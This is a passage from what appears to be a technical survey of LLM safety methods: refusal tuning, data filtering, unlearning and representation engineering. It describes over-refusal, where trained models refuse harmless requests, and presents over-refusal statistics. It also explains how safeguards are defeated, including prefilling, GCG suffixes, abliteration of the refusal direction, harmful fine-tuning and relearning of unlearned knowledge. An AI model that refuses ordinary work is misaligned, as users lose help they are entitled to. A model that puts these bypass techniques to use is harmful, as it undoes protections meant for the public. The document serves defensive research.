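# Combining refusal tuning, capability removal and representation engineering in language models

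## What the three methods change, and why they are combined

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Each prediction depends on two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. Training sets the weights, usually billions of them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model computes the activations as it processes a text, so they differ from text to text.

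Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large collection of documents. The model gains most of its factual knowledge in this phase. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Later training uses far less data. It turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can also change what the assistant will talk about. Fine-tuning is a short further run of training on a narrower set of examples.

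Safety methods can intervene at several of these points. Refusal tuning further trains a model to decline harmful requests. Capability removal makes a model unable to do something. It can be done through data filtering, which deletes documents on a hazardous topic before training, or through unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. Representation engineering reads or changes a model's activations to control its behaviour.

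### Three conditions for a harmful answer

If someone asks a model for the laboratory steps that would make a virus more transmissible, the model gives a harmful answer only if three conditions hold. Its training must make it more likely to start an answer than a refusal. The relevant knowledge must be in its weights or in the conversation, where the user may have pasted in a paper or a search tool may have fetched one. Finally, its activations must carry that knowledge into the output, which may not happen if something disturbs the computation, even when the knowledge is in the weights.

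Refusal tuning makes a model less willing to answer harmful requests. Data filtering and unlearning aim to limit the model's harmful knowledge. Representation engineering interferes with how the model turns that knowledge into output. Circuit breaking, one of its main forms, trains the model so that its activations on harmful material point away from their original direction, which causes generation to break down.

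There is some evidence that a model's willingness to answer is separate from its knowledge. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a test that scores the two separately, and found that jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safety training) tend to make the model less capable as well as more compliant, so it may agree to help and then help badly. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for unlearning on the grounds that a jailbreak can change whether a model answers but cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. They ran an automated prompt search against Yi-34B, a chat model, using one biology and one cybersecurity question that it refused. The search extracted the answers in fewer than 50 steps, but an unlearned copy still produced gibberish after 2,500. This result fits their argument, though two prompts are too few to measure the effect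 reliably.

It is much harder to tell whether a method has removed knowledge or only stopped it from reaching the output, because the model looks the same from outside in both cases. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to recover the right answers from unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which rules out one easy way of recovering the knowledge but doesn't show whether further training would restore it.

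The classes also overlap. Li and colleagues' RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) uses representation engineering for unlearning. It pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random target while holding activations on ordinary text in place. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) proposes a single method for both knowledge erasure and refusal. Refusal also depends on activations. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack through the prompt with one that deletes a "refusal direction" from the activations of two Llama chat models. Deleting the direction had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher, depending on the model and on who judged the answers. So it is safer to sort methods by the condition they target than by the technique they use.

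### Controls on data, learning and the deployed system

In practice, each method leaves a way to get a harmful answer, even though blocking any one condition should be enough if such an answer needs all three. Refusal tuning leaves the knowledge in the weights. Filtering cannot stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt. Steering adjusts activations while the model runs but does not change the weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without it.

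*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) groups the remedies by the stage at which they apply. Data controls shape what the model trains on. Learning controls change its weights or representations. System controls surround the deployed model with input and output filters, monitors, and rules about which tools it may use. Of the methods in this report, data filtering is a data control and the rest, including refusal tuning, unlearning and representation engineering, are learning controls, so a developer could apply them all and still have no system controls.

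Siddiqui and colleagues mainly argue that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be dangerous elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control, as they define it, sets limits that hold in every context. A developer who treats those limits as a by-product of alignment will tend to rely on later training alone and neglect the data and the surrounding system.

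They also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. In their account, training on refusals or human preferences mostly suppresses capabilities, while filtering and some unlearning methods could remove them. They concede, however, that unlearned knowledge may leave traces that later re-emerge. They argue that representation engineering can only suppress capabilities, because it leaves the weights unchanged. This is true of steering, which is what they mean by the term, but not of circuit breaking or RMU, which use activations as a training target and change the weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether those changes remove a capability.

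Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate limits. They reply that anything sensitive to context can be manipulated through context. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to remove without damaging general reasoning. They reply that imperfect removal still stops attackers with limited resources, who make up most of the realistic ones. This is sensible, but it weakens their position, because a limit meant to hold in every context now holds only against attackers who lack the resources to get round it. They also conjecture that most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment comes from capability control. They cite over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) as support, but offer no experiment that separates the two effects.

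They conclude that, in practice, several controls should be used together. This helps only to the extent that the controls fail independently, and *Defenses at Odds* (2026) found that a later defence can preserve, strengthen or weaken an earlier one.

### Kinds of test

The methods target different conditions, so a test that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The experiments in later sections use six kinds of test.

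| Test | What the tester changes | What it mainly probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Nothing | Ordinary behaviour, as a baseline |
| Adversarial prompts | The wording of the request, or the text around it | Willingness, and knowledge that a plain question does not draw out |
| Hazardous information in the prompt | The prompt now contains the answer | Whether the model will use knowledge that it did not have to learn |
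| Altered activations | The internal numbers during processing | Whether a block on willingness or on the passage to output can be undone from inside |
| Harmless fine-tuning | The weights, using unrelated text | Whether ordinary adaptation brings a suppressed capability back |
| Hostile fine-tuning | The weights, using hazardous text | How much effort it takes to restore or teach the capability |

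Anyone who can prompt a model can attempt the tests that work through the prompt. Tests that alter activations require access to the model's internals, and tests that fine-tune the model require either its weights or a developer's fine-tuning service. These last two kinds matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues used all six. To test the effect of information in the prompt, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract that contained the answer. They used the same fine-tuning procedure for the harmless and hostile versions, but trained on Wikipedia articles for the first and about 305 million tokens of hazard-related biology papers for the second. The harmless version can reveal more because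 general encyclopedia text teaches very little specialist virology. If the right answers come back after such training, the knowledge was probably in the weights all along. If they come back after hostile fine-tuning, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned it afresh, and the main clue is how quickly the answers return.

### Measures of knowledge

The usual measure of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues built it from 3,668 multiple-choice questions, roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark is a proxy because the experts who wrote it asked about precursors to dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, and left out the dangerous knowledge itself. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions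 they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

A model that scores near 25% probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, or at least does not provide it when asked. But a high score does not make a model dangerous, since building a weapon also takes the ability to put facts together in the right order.

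Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model with no relevant knowledge could score well above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used cloze questions, which do not show the options together. The tester instead measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer on its own, with a correction for length. Of the original set, 1,076 questions suited this format. A low cloze score is better evidence of missing knowledge than a low multiple-choice score, because the model has no options to compare.

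A safety method that ruined the whole model would also reduce its WMDP score to chance, so researchers report general ability as well, most often using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still uses both tests. Li and colleagues tested an early form of RMU, then called CUT, on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on its cybersecurity questions, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, scores on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the target, fell sharply. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report MMLU results separately for high-school and college biology, where collateral damage would show first, and for the 53 subjects not closely related to the filtered biology.

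Neither test can establish whether an unlearned model matches one that was never trained on the material, because nobody knows exactly which pretraining documents taught a given fact. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by inventing the facts. They generated 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, fine-tuned models on all of them, and then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. The pairs to forget form the forget set and the rest form the retain set. Since the authors exist nowhere else, researchers can train a comparison model on no data about the forgotten ones.

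TOFU measures model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines performance on the retained authors, on real authors and on general facts. Forget quality is based on a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. A low ratio means that the model still gives the true answer a higher probability, even if it no longer recites the original wording. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model can be distinguished from the comparison model. Maini and colleagues tried four baseline methods, and none was effective at unlearning. The benchmark is still widely used, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). Because its facts are harmless and recently learned, success on TOFU is evidence of clean deletion but only indirect evidence of safety.

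### Attack success rate

For willingness the standard measure is attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer. *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for automated attack tests, defines it for a harmful behaviour *y* and *N* test prompts as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply to prompt *x*ᵢ and *c* is a judge that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Nearly all the trouble is in *c*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored them with three judging procedures. The average success rate was 68.3% when the judge merely looked for refusal phrases, 20.0% with a trained classifier, and 26.8% with a language model that rated how specific and convincing each reply was. One attack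 scored 96.0% by refusal phrases and 2.7% by the language model. On one of the target models, most of the replies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed for this attack only restated the request.

The number of attempts also matters, because one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time will therefore succeed at least once in 90 tries about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect without any attack. In their main benchmark, Llama 2 gave no harmful answer to any of 50 unaltered requests, but when they sampled 100 replies to each, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

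Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attack testing and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. They then applied eight judges from this literature to the same 1,040 replies, and the measured rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 3 the safer of two models and another rated it the less safe, but only the second difference remained significant after statistical correction. The team's own labels, from a single annotator, showed little difference between the two models.

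These disagreements affect any comparison of the three methods. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack measures only the model's willingness to comply. If an unlearned or circuit-broken model answers a hazardous request with gibberish, that judge records a successful attack because the model did not refuse, while a judge that requires usable content records a failed one.

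## Refusal tuning: training a model to decline

A model that has learned only to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. The most direct remedy is supervised refusal training, in which a developer trains the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The developer also includes harmless prompts with helpful answers, since the model could otherwise do well in training by refusing everything. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 harmful prompts, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples from two tests of over-refusal.

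Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired output. For a prompt *x* and a target reply *y*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

*θ* stands for the weights, |*y*| is the number of tokens in the reply, and *π*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) is the probability the model assigns to token *t* given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reply. If the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the first token of a refusal, that token adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the token adds about 0.1.

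The formula has no term for the harmful answer, so harmful answers become less likely only because the refusal takes up more of the total probability. This works well on plain requests. Xie and colleagues gave supervised refusal training to a copy of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight chat model, and it then gave harmful answers to 0.2% of them. When they added a suffix found by GCG, an automated search for strings that break refusals, the rate rose to 62.0%. The original chat model's rate on the same test was 24.0%, so the extra refusal training seems to have made the model easier to attack.

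### Learning from pairs of replies

Preference training shows the model a bad reply alongside a good one. The older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed how to skip the reward model. They assumed, as the older method usually does, that the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends on the difference between the replies' hidden rewards. They then rewrote each reward in terms of the language model's probabilities. This introduces a term that is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

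The result is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *y*_w and a dispreferred reply *y*_l. For safety training, *y*_w is a refusal or another safe reply, and *y*_l is a harmful answer. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

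The reference model *π*_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before this training began. Each fraction compares the current model's probability for a whole reply with the reference model's. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant *β* controls how closely training holds the model to the reference. With a smaller *β*, the model must move further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount.

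In an invented pair, the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −40 and the harmful answer −30, and *β* is 0.1.

| State of the model | Refusal | Harmful answer | *β* × bracket | Loss | Weight on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −30 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| After useful updates | −35 | −45 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| After a move the wrong way | −45 | −25 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

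In the second row, the refusal has gained 5 and the harmful answer has lost 15, so the bracket is 20. The last column gives the factor, apart from *β*, by which DPO scales the update for this pair. This factor is small for pairs the model already ranks well and large for pairs it ranks badly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. If the refusal fell to −42 and the harmful answer to −52, the loss would again be 0.13, even though the refusal would be less likely than before training.

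DPO therefore relies on correct labels. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a language-model judge to check two widely used public datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of two replies. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe, because the label reflected helpfulness. Training on such pairs unchanged could teach a model to favour harmful text.

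Kumar and colleagues filtered out these pairs and trained three models of 8 to 9 billion weights, starting from versions whose refusals other developers had removed. After standard DPO, the models ranked 84% to 89% of held-out pairs correctly. But on three other collections of harmful prompts they still gave harmful replies 23.5% of the time on average, and five kinds of attack succeeded 37.4% of the time. A curriculum that presented easy pairs before hard ones and updated the reference model between stages cut these two rates to 9.9% and 20.9%. The team counted a pair as easy if the untrained model's own reply was closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. The gain was largest for types of harm that were rare in the training data, so the order of the examples affects how far refusal generalises.

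### Training against perturbed inputs

Another approach is to attack the model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. Searching for adversarial text at every step is slow, because the search must try out discrete tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a model converts each token before processing it, and an algorithm can adjust these numbers smoothly. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), looks for a small change *δ* to the embeddings of a harmful prompt that makes a given harmful answer *ŷ* as likely as possible. It then updates the weights to reduce

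$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the safe reply *y* more likely, and the second makes the harmful one less likely. The third trains the model to give a useful answer *y*_u to a harmless prompt *x*_u. A limit on the size of *δ* keeps the perturbed prompt close to the original, and cut-offs stop the first two terms from dominating. R2D2, an earlier method that trains against adversarial text, needed 299 times as much computation.

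The third term is essential. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that without its harmless data, CAT can collapse into refusing safe prompts. Even with such data, R2D2 often refused harmless requests. Earlier evaluations had missed this because they measured usefulness without the chat format used for real users' messages. Xhonneux and colleagues also proposed CAPO, which replaces all three terms with a preference loss similar to DPO's. CAPO needs no harmless data because its reference model keeps the trained model from drifting into constant refusal.

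Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which trains a model to resist changes to its embeddings, also appears to help against text attacks, though it isn't obvious that it should. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified, linear version of the architecture, that a bound on error under text attacks tightens as the training perturbations grow. Tests on full-sized models also suggest that CAT helps. On Llama 2 7B, Xie and colleagues measured a GCG attack success rate of 42.0% after supervised refusal training and 14.0% after CAT. The CAT model also refused fewer harmless requests, 17.5% compared with 51.0%.

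### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. On harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they made the base model, which had no safety training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Even a base model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, because text that opens that way usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by changing little more than the opening.

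A two-part reply shows why this is fragile. If *h*₁ is the first token of a harmful answer *h* and *h*₍>₁₎ is the rest, then

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x,\, h_1)$$

Refusal tuning can reduce the probability of a harmful response to almost zero just by making its opening unlikely. The probability that the model continues the response once it has begun can stay close to one, so an attacker who supplies the opening bypasses the training. Qi and colleagues tested this attack, called prefilling, and obtained harmful output 42.1% of the time with 5 tokens supplied and 57.0% with 40.

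Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the data. People who write example refusals don't begin with part of a harmful answer, and a model that already refuses at once rarely produces such a reply for a reward model to penalise. So they made examples by joining the start of a harmful answer to a refusal. Further training on 256 of these, mixed with harmless data, cut the two prefilling rates to 2.8% and 4.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still weakened the model's refusals, though less in several cases.

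Fine-tuning is the more serious threat for open-weight models. Six updates of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the ordinary chat model's harmful-answer rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues also tested a training loss that penalises changes to those tokens. With this loss, a full run of the same attack produced a harmful-answer rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the usual loss. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could enforce this loss, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use a different one.

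Later studies complicate the view that the safeguard is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful replies and found that the activations at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the reply went on. The model therefore seems to keep detecting the harm even as it continues to write. Training can also affect tokens further into the reply. Kumar and colleagues' curriculum reduced the log-probability of each token between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe replies by 9.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

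### One refusal direction or several

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations, which at any point in its computation can be pictured as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in this space by taking the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they removed the activations' component along this direction, chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests began to answer them. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Xie and colleagues later observed that prompt-based jailbreaks also weaken the activations along this direction, which suggests that jailbreaking a model and removing the direction disable the same mechanism.

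Newer evidence suggests that one direction is only part of the refusal mechanism. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction from Qwen2.5 7B gave an attack success rate of 77%, while removing five gave 96%. To check that the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model, the study also tested random directions, which had no effect on refusal in most models. In the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, they raised the success rate from 22% to 45%, so that model's results are harder to interpret.

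The number of directions may also depend on how the developer trains refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) varied the wording of the refusals in the training data. When the refusals had 8 different openings, removing a single direction lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points, compared with up to 37.5 points when they had 16. Models were most vulnerable when they had just learned to refuse reliably, and became less so with further training. A single dominant direction could therefore be partly a product of stock phrases, which also make refusals shallow.

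### Training a model to rebuild its refusal

DeepRefusal, proposed by Xie and colleagues, removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. They find the direction once, before training. While the model processes each example, they delete the direction at randomly chosen layers (the successive stages of the computation) and token positions. They also start some replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues did. Their results for Llama 3 8B separate the effect of deleting the direction from that of starting replies with harmful text. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, and CodeAttack disguises a harmful request as a programming task.

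| Training | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised refusal training | 82.7 | 83.5 | 58.8 |
| With harmful openings | 3.0 | 77.7 | 46.7 |
| With random deletion of the direction | 83.7 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| DeepRefusal (both) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each addition fixes the weakness it targets and has almost no effect on the other. Shallow refusals and dependence on one direction are therefore separate problems, at least in this model, even if stock phrasing contributes to both. None of the training used CodeAttack, so the last column is the best evidence here that the combination generalises.

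Other models did less well. CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time against the DeepRefusal version of Mistral 7B, compared with 15.4% for a circuit-broken version. On Llama 2, removing the refusal direction still worked 36.9% of the time. Directions calculated in several other ways had almost no effect on Llama 3, but those tests predate the five-direction method. Llama 3's MMLU score barely changed, but its rating on MT-bench, a test of conversation, dropped from 6.89 to 5.94. Xie and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal. They did not test fine-tuning attacks.

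Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, propose a related method called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). "Abliteration" commonly means deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights. At each training step, ART simulates this deletion and trains the altered model to make harmful text less likely, whereas DeepRefusal trains the altered model to produce a refusal. On Gemma 3 1B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Kuo and colleagues counted a success if any of many variants of the deletion worked on a prompt, so both rates are for an attacker who keeps trying.

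ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut abliteration's success rate by 34 percentage points but had no effect on fine-tuning attacks. When the team added ART to TAR, a defence that trains against simulated fine-tuning, fine-tuning attacks succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. The combination protected relatively well against both attacks, but an attacker with the weights would still succeed often.

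### What refusal adds to a stack

Refusal can take account of who seems to be asking and why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so might someone trying to make a virus evade immunity. Unlearning would take the answer away from both, whereas a model with safety training can answer or decline depending on the conversation.

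Refusal tuning can also cover harms that require no special knowledge. Kumar and colleagues' definition of unsafe replies included hate speech and harassment along with dangerous information. A developer can filter virology papers out of the training data, but writing a threatening letter takes only ordinary language and some facts about the victim. That ability doesn't come from any particular set of documents, and a model that lost it would probably lose much of its ability to write letters. Capability removal does little to prevent harms like this, so a stack needs refusal or some control on the output.

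The main weakness of refusal is that the knowledge stays in the model. When Kuo and colleagues abliterated Llama 3.1 8B, its attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 7% to 97%. A single abliterated version scored 67.0% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% before, so its general knowledge was almost unchanged. The attack involved no training on harmful text, so the model already contained whatever it put into its harmful answers. However, the 97% comes from an automated judge of harmfulness, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

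A second weakness is that the model must infer the user's purpose from text that the user controls. An attacker can invent a harmless purpose, or split a request that the model would refuse into several innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. Better training cannot fully solve this, because a legitimate user and an attacker may send the same words. Wybitul proposes that the provider check identities or professional certificates before releasing sensitive material. He estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The proposal is untested, and it can't protect an open-weight model.

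### Why stronger refusal affects harmless requests

The same reliance on text leads to over-refusal. Training on harmful prompts makes a model more likely to refuse anything that resembles them, including many harmless prompts. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites "how do I kill a Python process?", a routine programming question that shares its verb with a question about murder. Training on harmless examples counteracts this, but the examples can't include every innocent use of an alarming word.

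Training a model against attacks tends to make it refuse a wider range of inputs. CAT teaches the model to refuse every input within a certain distance of a harmful prompt, and some harmless prompts may lie within that distance. DeepRefusal goes further by teaching the model to refuse even when its usual internal signal for refusal is missing. That signal is also missing or weak for harmless requests, so the model has to rely on other, possibly less precise cues to tell them from harmful ones.

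Xie and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The researchers varied the probability of deleting the direction during training. With no deletion, Llama 3 refused 20.0% of the harmless test prompts. At a probability of 0.5, the setting they recommend, it refused 28.5%, and at 1 it refused 49.5%. A probability of 0.5 gave nearly all the protection, so higher settings mostly added mistaken refusals. The test prompts were not used in training, but they came from the same two collections as some of the training examples, so over-refusal on unfamiliar prompts could be higher.

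The trade-off between resisting attacks and over-refusing is clearest when a developer strengthens a single method, and much less regular between methods. Supervised refusal training made Mistral 7B refuse 33.0% of harmless prompts, yet prefilling attacks still succeeded 91.0% of the time. DeepRefusal brought those figures down to 8.5% and 0.2%. Kumar and colleagues also made their models harder to attack while keeping over-refusal near zero on one of the two test collections. A high refusal rate on harmless requests is therefore no evidence that a model will resist an attack.

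## Capability removal: filtering data and unlearning

Capability removal aims to keep harmful knowledge out of a model, so that an attacker who gets past a refusal still can't obtain it. Developers can filter the training data or use unlearning, which takes far less compute. The two methods can produce similar results on ordinary tests, but they differ when someone trains the model further, because most unlearned knowledge then comes back.

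### Filtering before training

Pretraining datasets are too large for people to read, so developers filter them in stages. They first use keywords, such as the names of pathogens and laboratory techniques, to flag documents that might be hazardous. Keyword matching is fast, but it can flag a newspaper report of an outbreak as well as a paper on making a virus more transmissible. A classifier, usually a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, therefore scores each flagged document. The developers delete the documents that score above a threshold and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

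Filtering will usually miss some hazardous text. In a hypothetical collection with 10,000 hazardous documents, keywords might flag 500,000 documents for a classifier to score, including 9,500 of the hazardous ones. If the classifier catches 95% of those, the filter removes 9,025 hazardous documents and misses 975. If the classifier also misclassifies 2% of the harmless documents it scores, the filter removes 9,810 harmless documents, more than the number of hazardous ones. Lowering the classifier's threshold would remove more hazardous text but also more ordinary biology.

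Filtering also has to happen before training, so it doesn't help a developer who already has a model and discovers a new hazard. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call filtering followed by new pretraining impractical because the datasets are so large. O'Brien and colleagues have since done it for models with 6.9 billion weights, so the remaining objection is the cost at larger scales.

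In return, filtering can produce real absence. Deeb and Roger define this with a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the true answer, *θ* the weights after ordinary training and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

The mutual information *I* measures how much we can learn about one quantity from another. The condition therefore means that if the organisation had been founded in the other year, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way. A model meets the condition automatically if no document in its training data stated or implied the date. A model fails if its weights still encode the date, even if it never outputs the date and does well on ordinary tests.

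In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had never seen ten of TOFU's fictitious authors and trained it on related questions that did not contain the answers. After 47 steps it still named none of the ten. Unlearned models often recovered the names under the same kind of training.

### Four unlearning objectives

Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Gradient ascent reverses the direction for the forget set:

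$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta_t)$$

Here *η* is the step size, and the loss is the average of −log *π*_θ(*y* | *x*) over the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the updates continue long after the model has stopped producing the text. The formula does not include the retain set, so nothing protects the model's other abilities. In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent against harmful answers in Qwen2.5 3B. MMLU accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8%, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 15.2 to 26.7.

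Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

Minimising this objective raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, with *α* setting the balance. At *α* = 0 it reduces to gradient ascent. The retain term protects only abilities that the retain set covers, and the loss on the forget set can still grow without limit, so the developer has to choose *α* and the length of training carefully.

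Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the forgetting slow down by itself. It keeps the dispreferred half of the DPO loss, with the text to be forgotten as the dispreferred reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For one example in the forget set *D*_f, the NPO loss is (2/*β*) log(1 + *r*^*β*), where *r* is the ratio of the text's current probability to its original one. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2*r*^*β*/(1 + *r*^*β*). At the start, *r* and the multiplier are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With *β* = 0.1, the multiplier drops to 0.54 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 10, and to 0.09 once it has fallen by 30. Because its updates shrink, NPO does less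 damage to the model than gradient ascent, but it does not use the retain set either, so researchers often add a retain loss.

RMU works on activations instead of output probabilities. Write *h*_θ(*x*, *t*) for the model's activations at one chosen layer when it processes token *t* of text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*, *t*) for those of the frozen original. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(x,t)-c\,u\big\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(x,t)-h_0(x,t)\big\|^2$$

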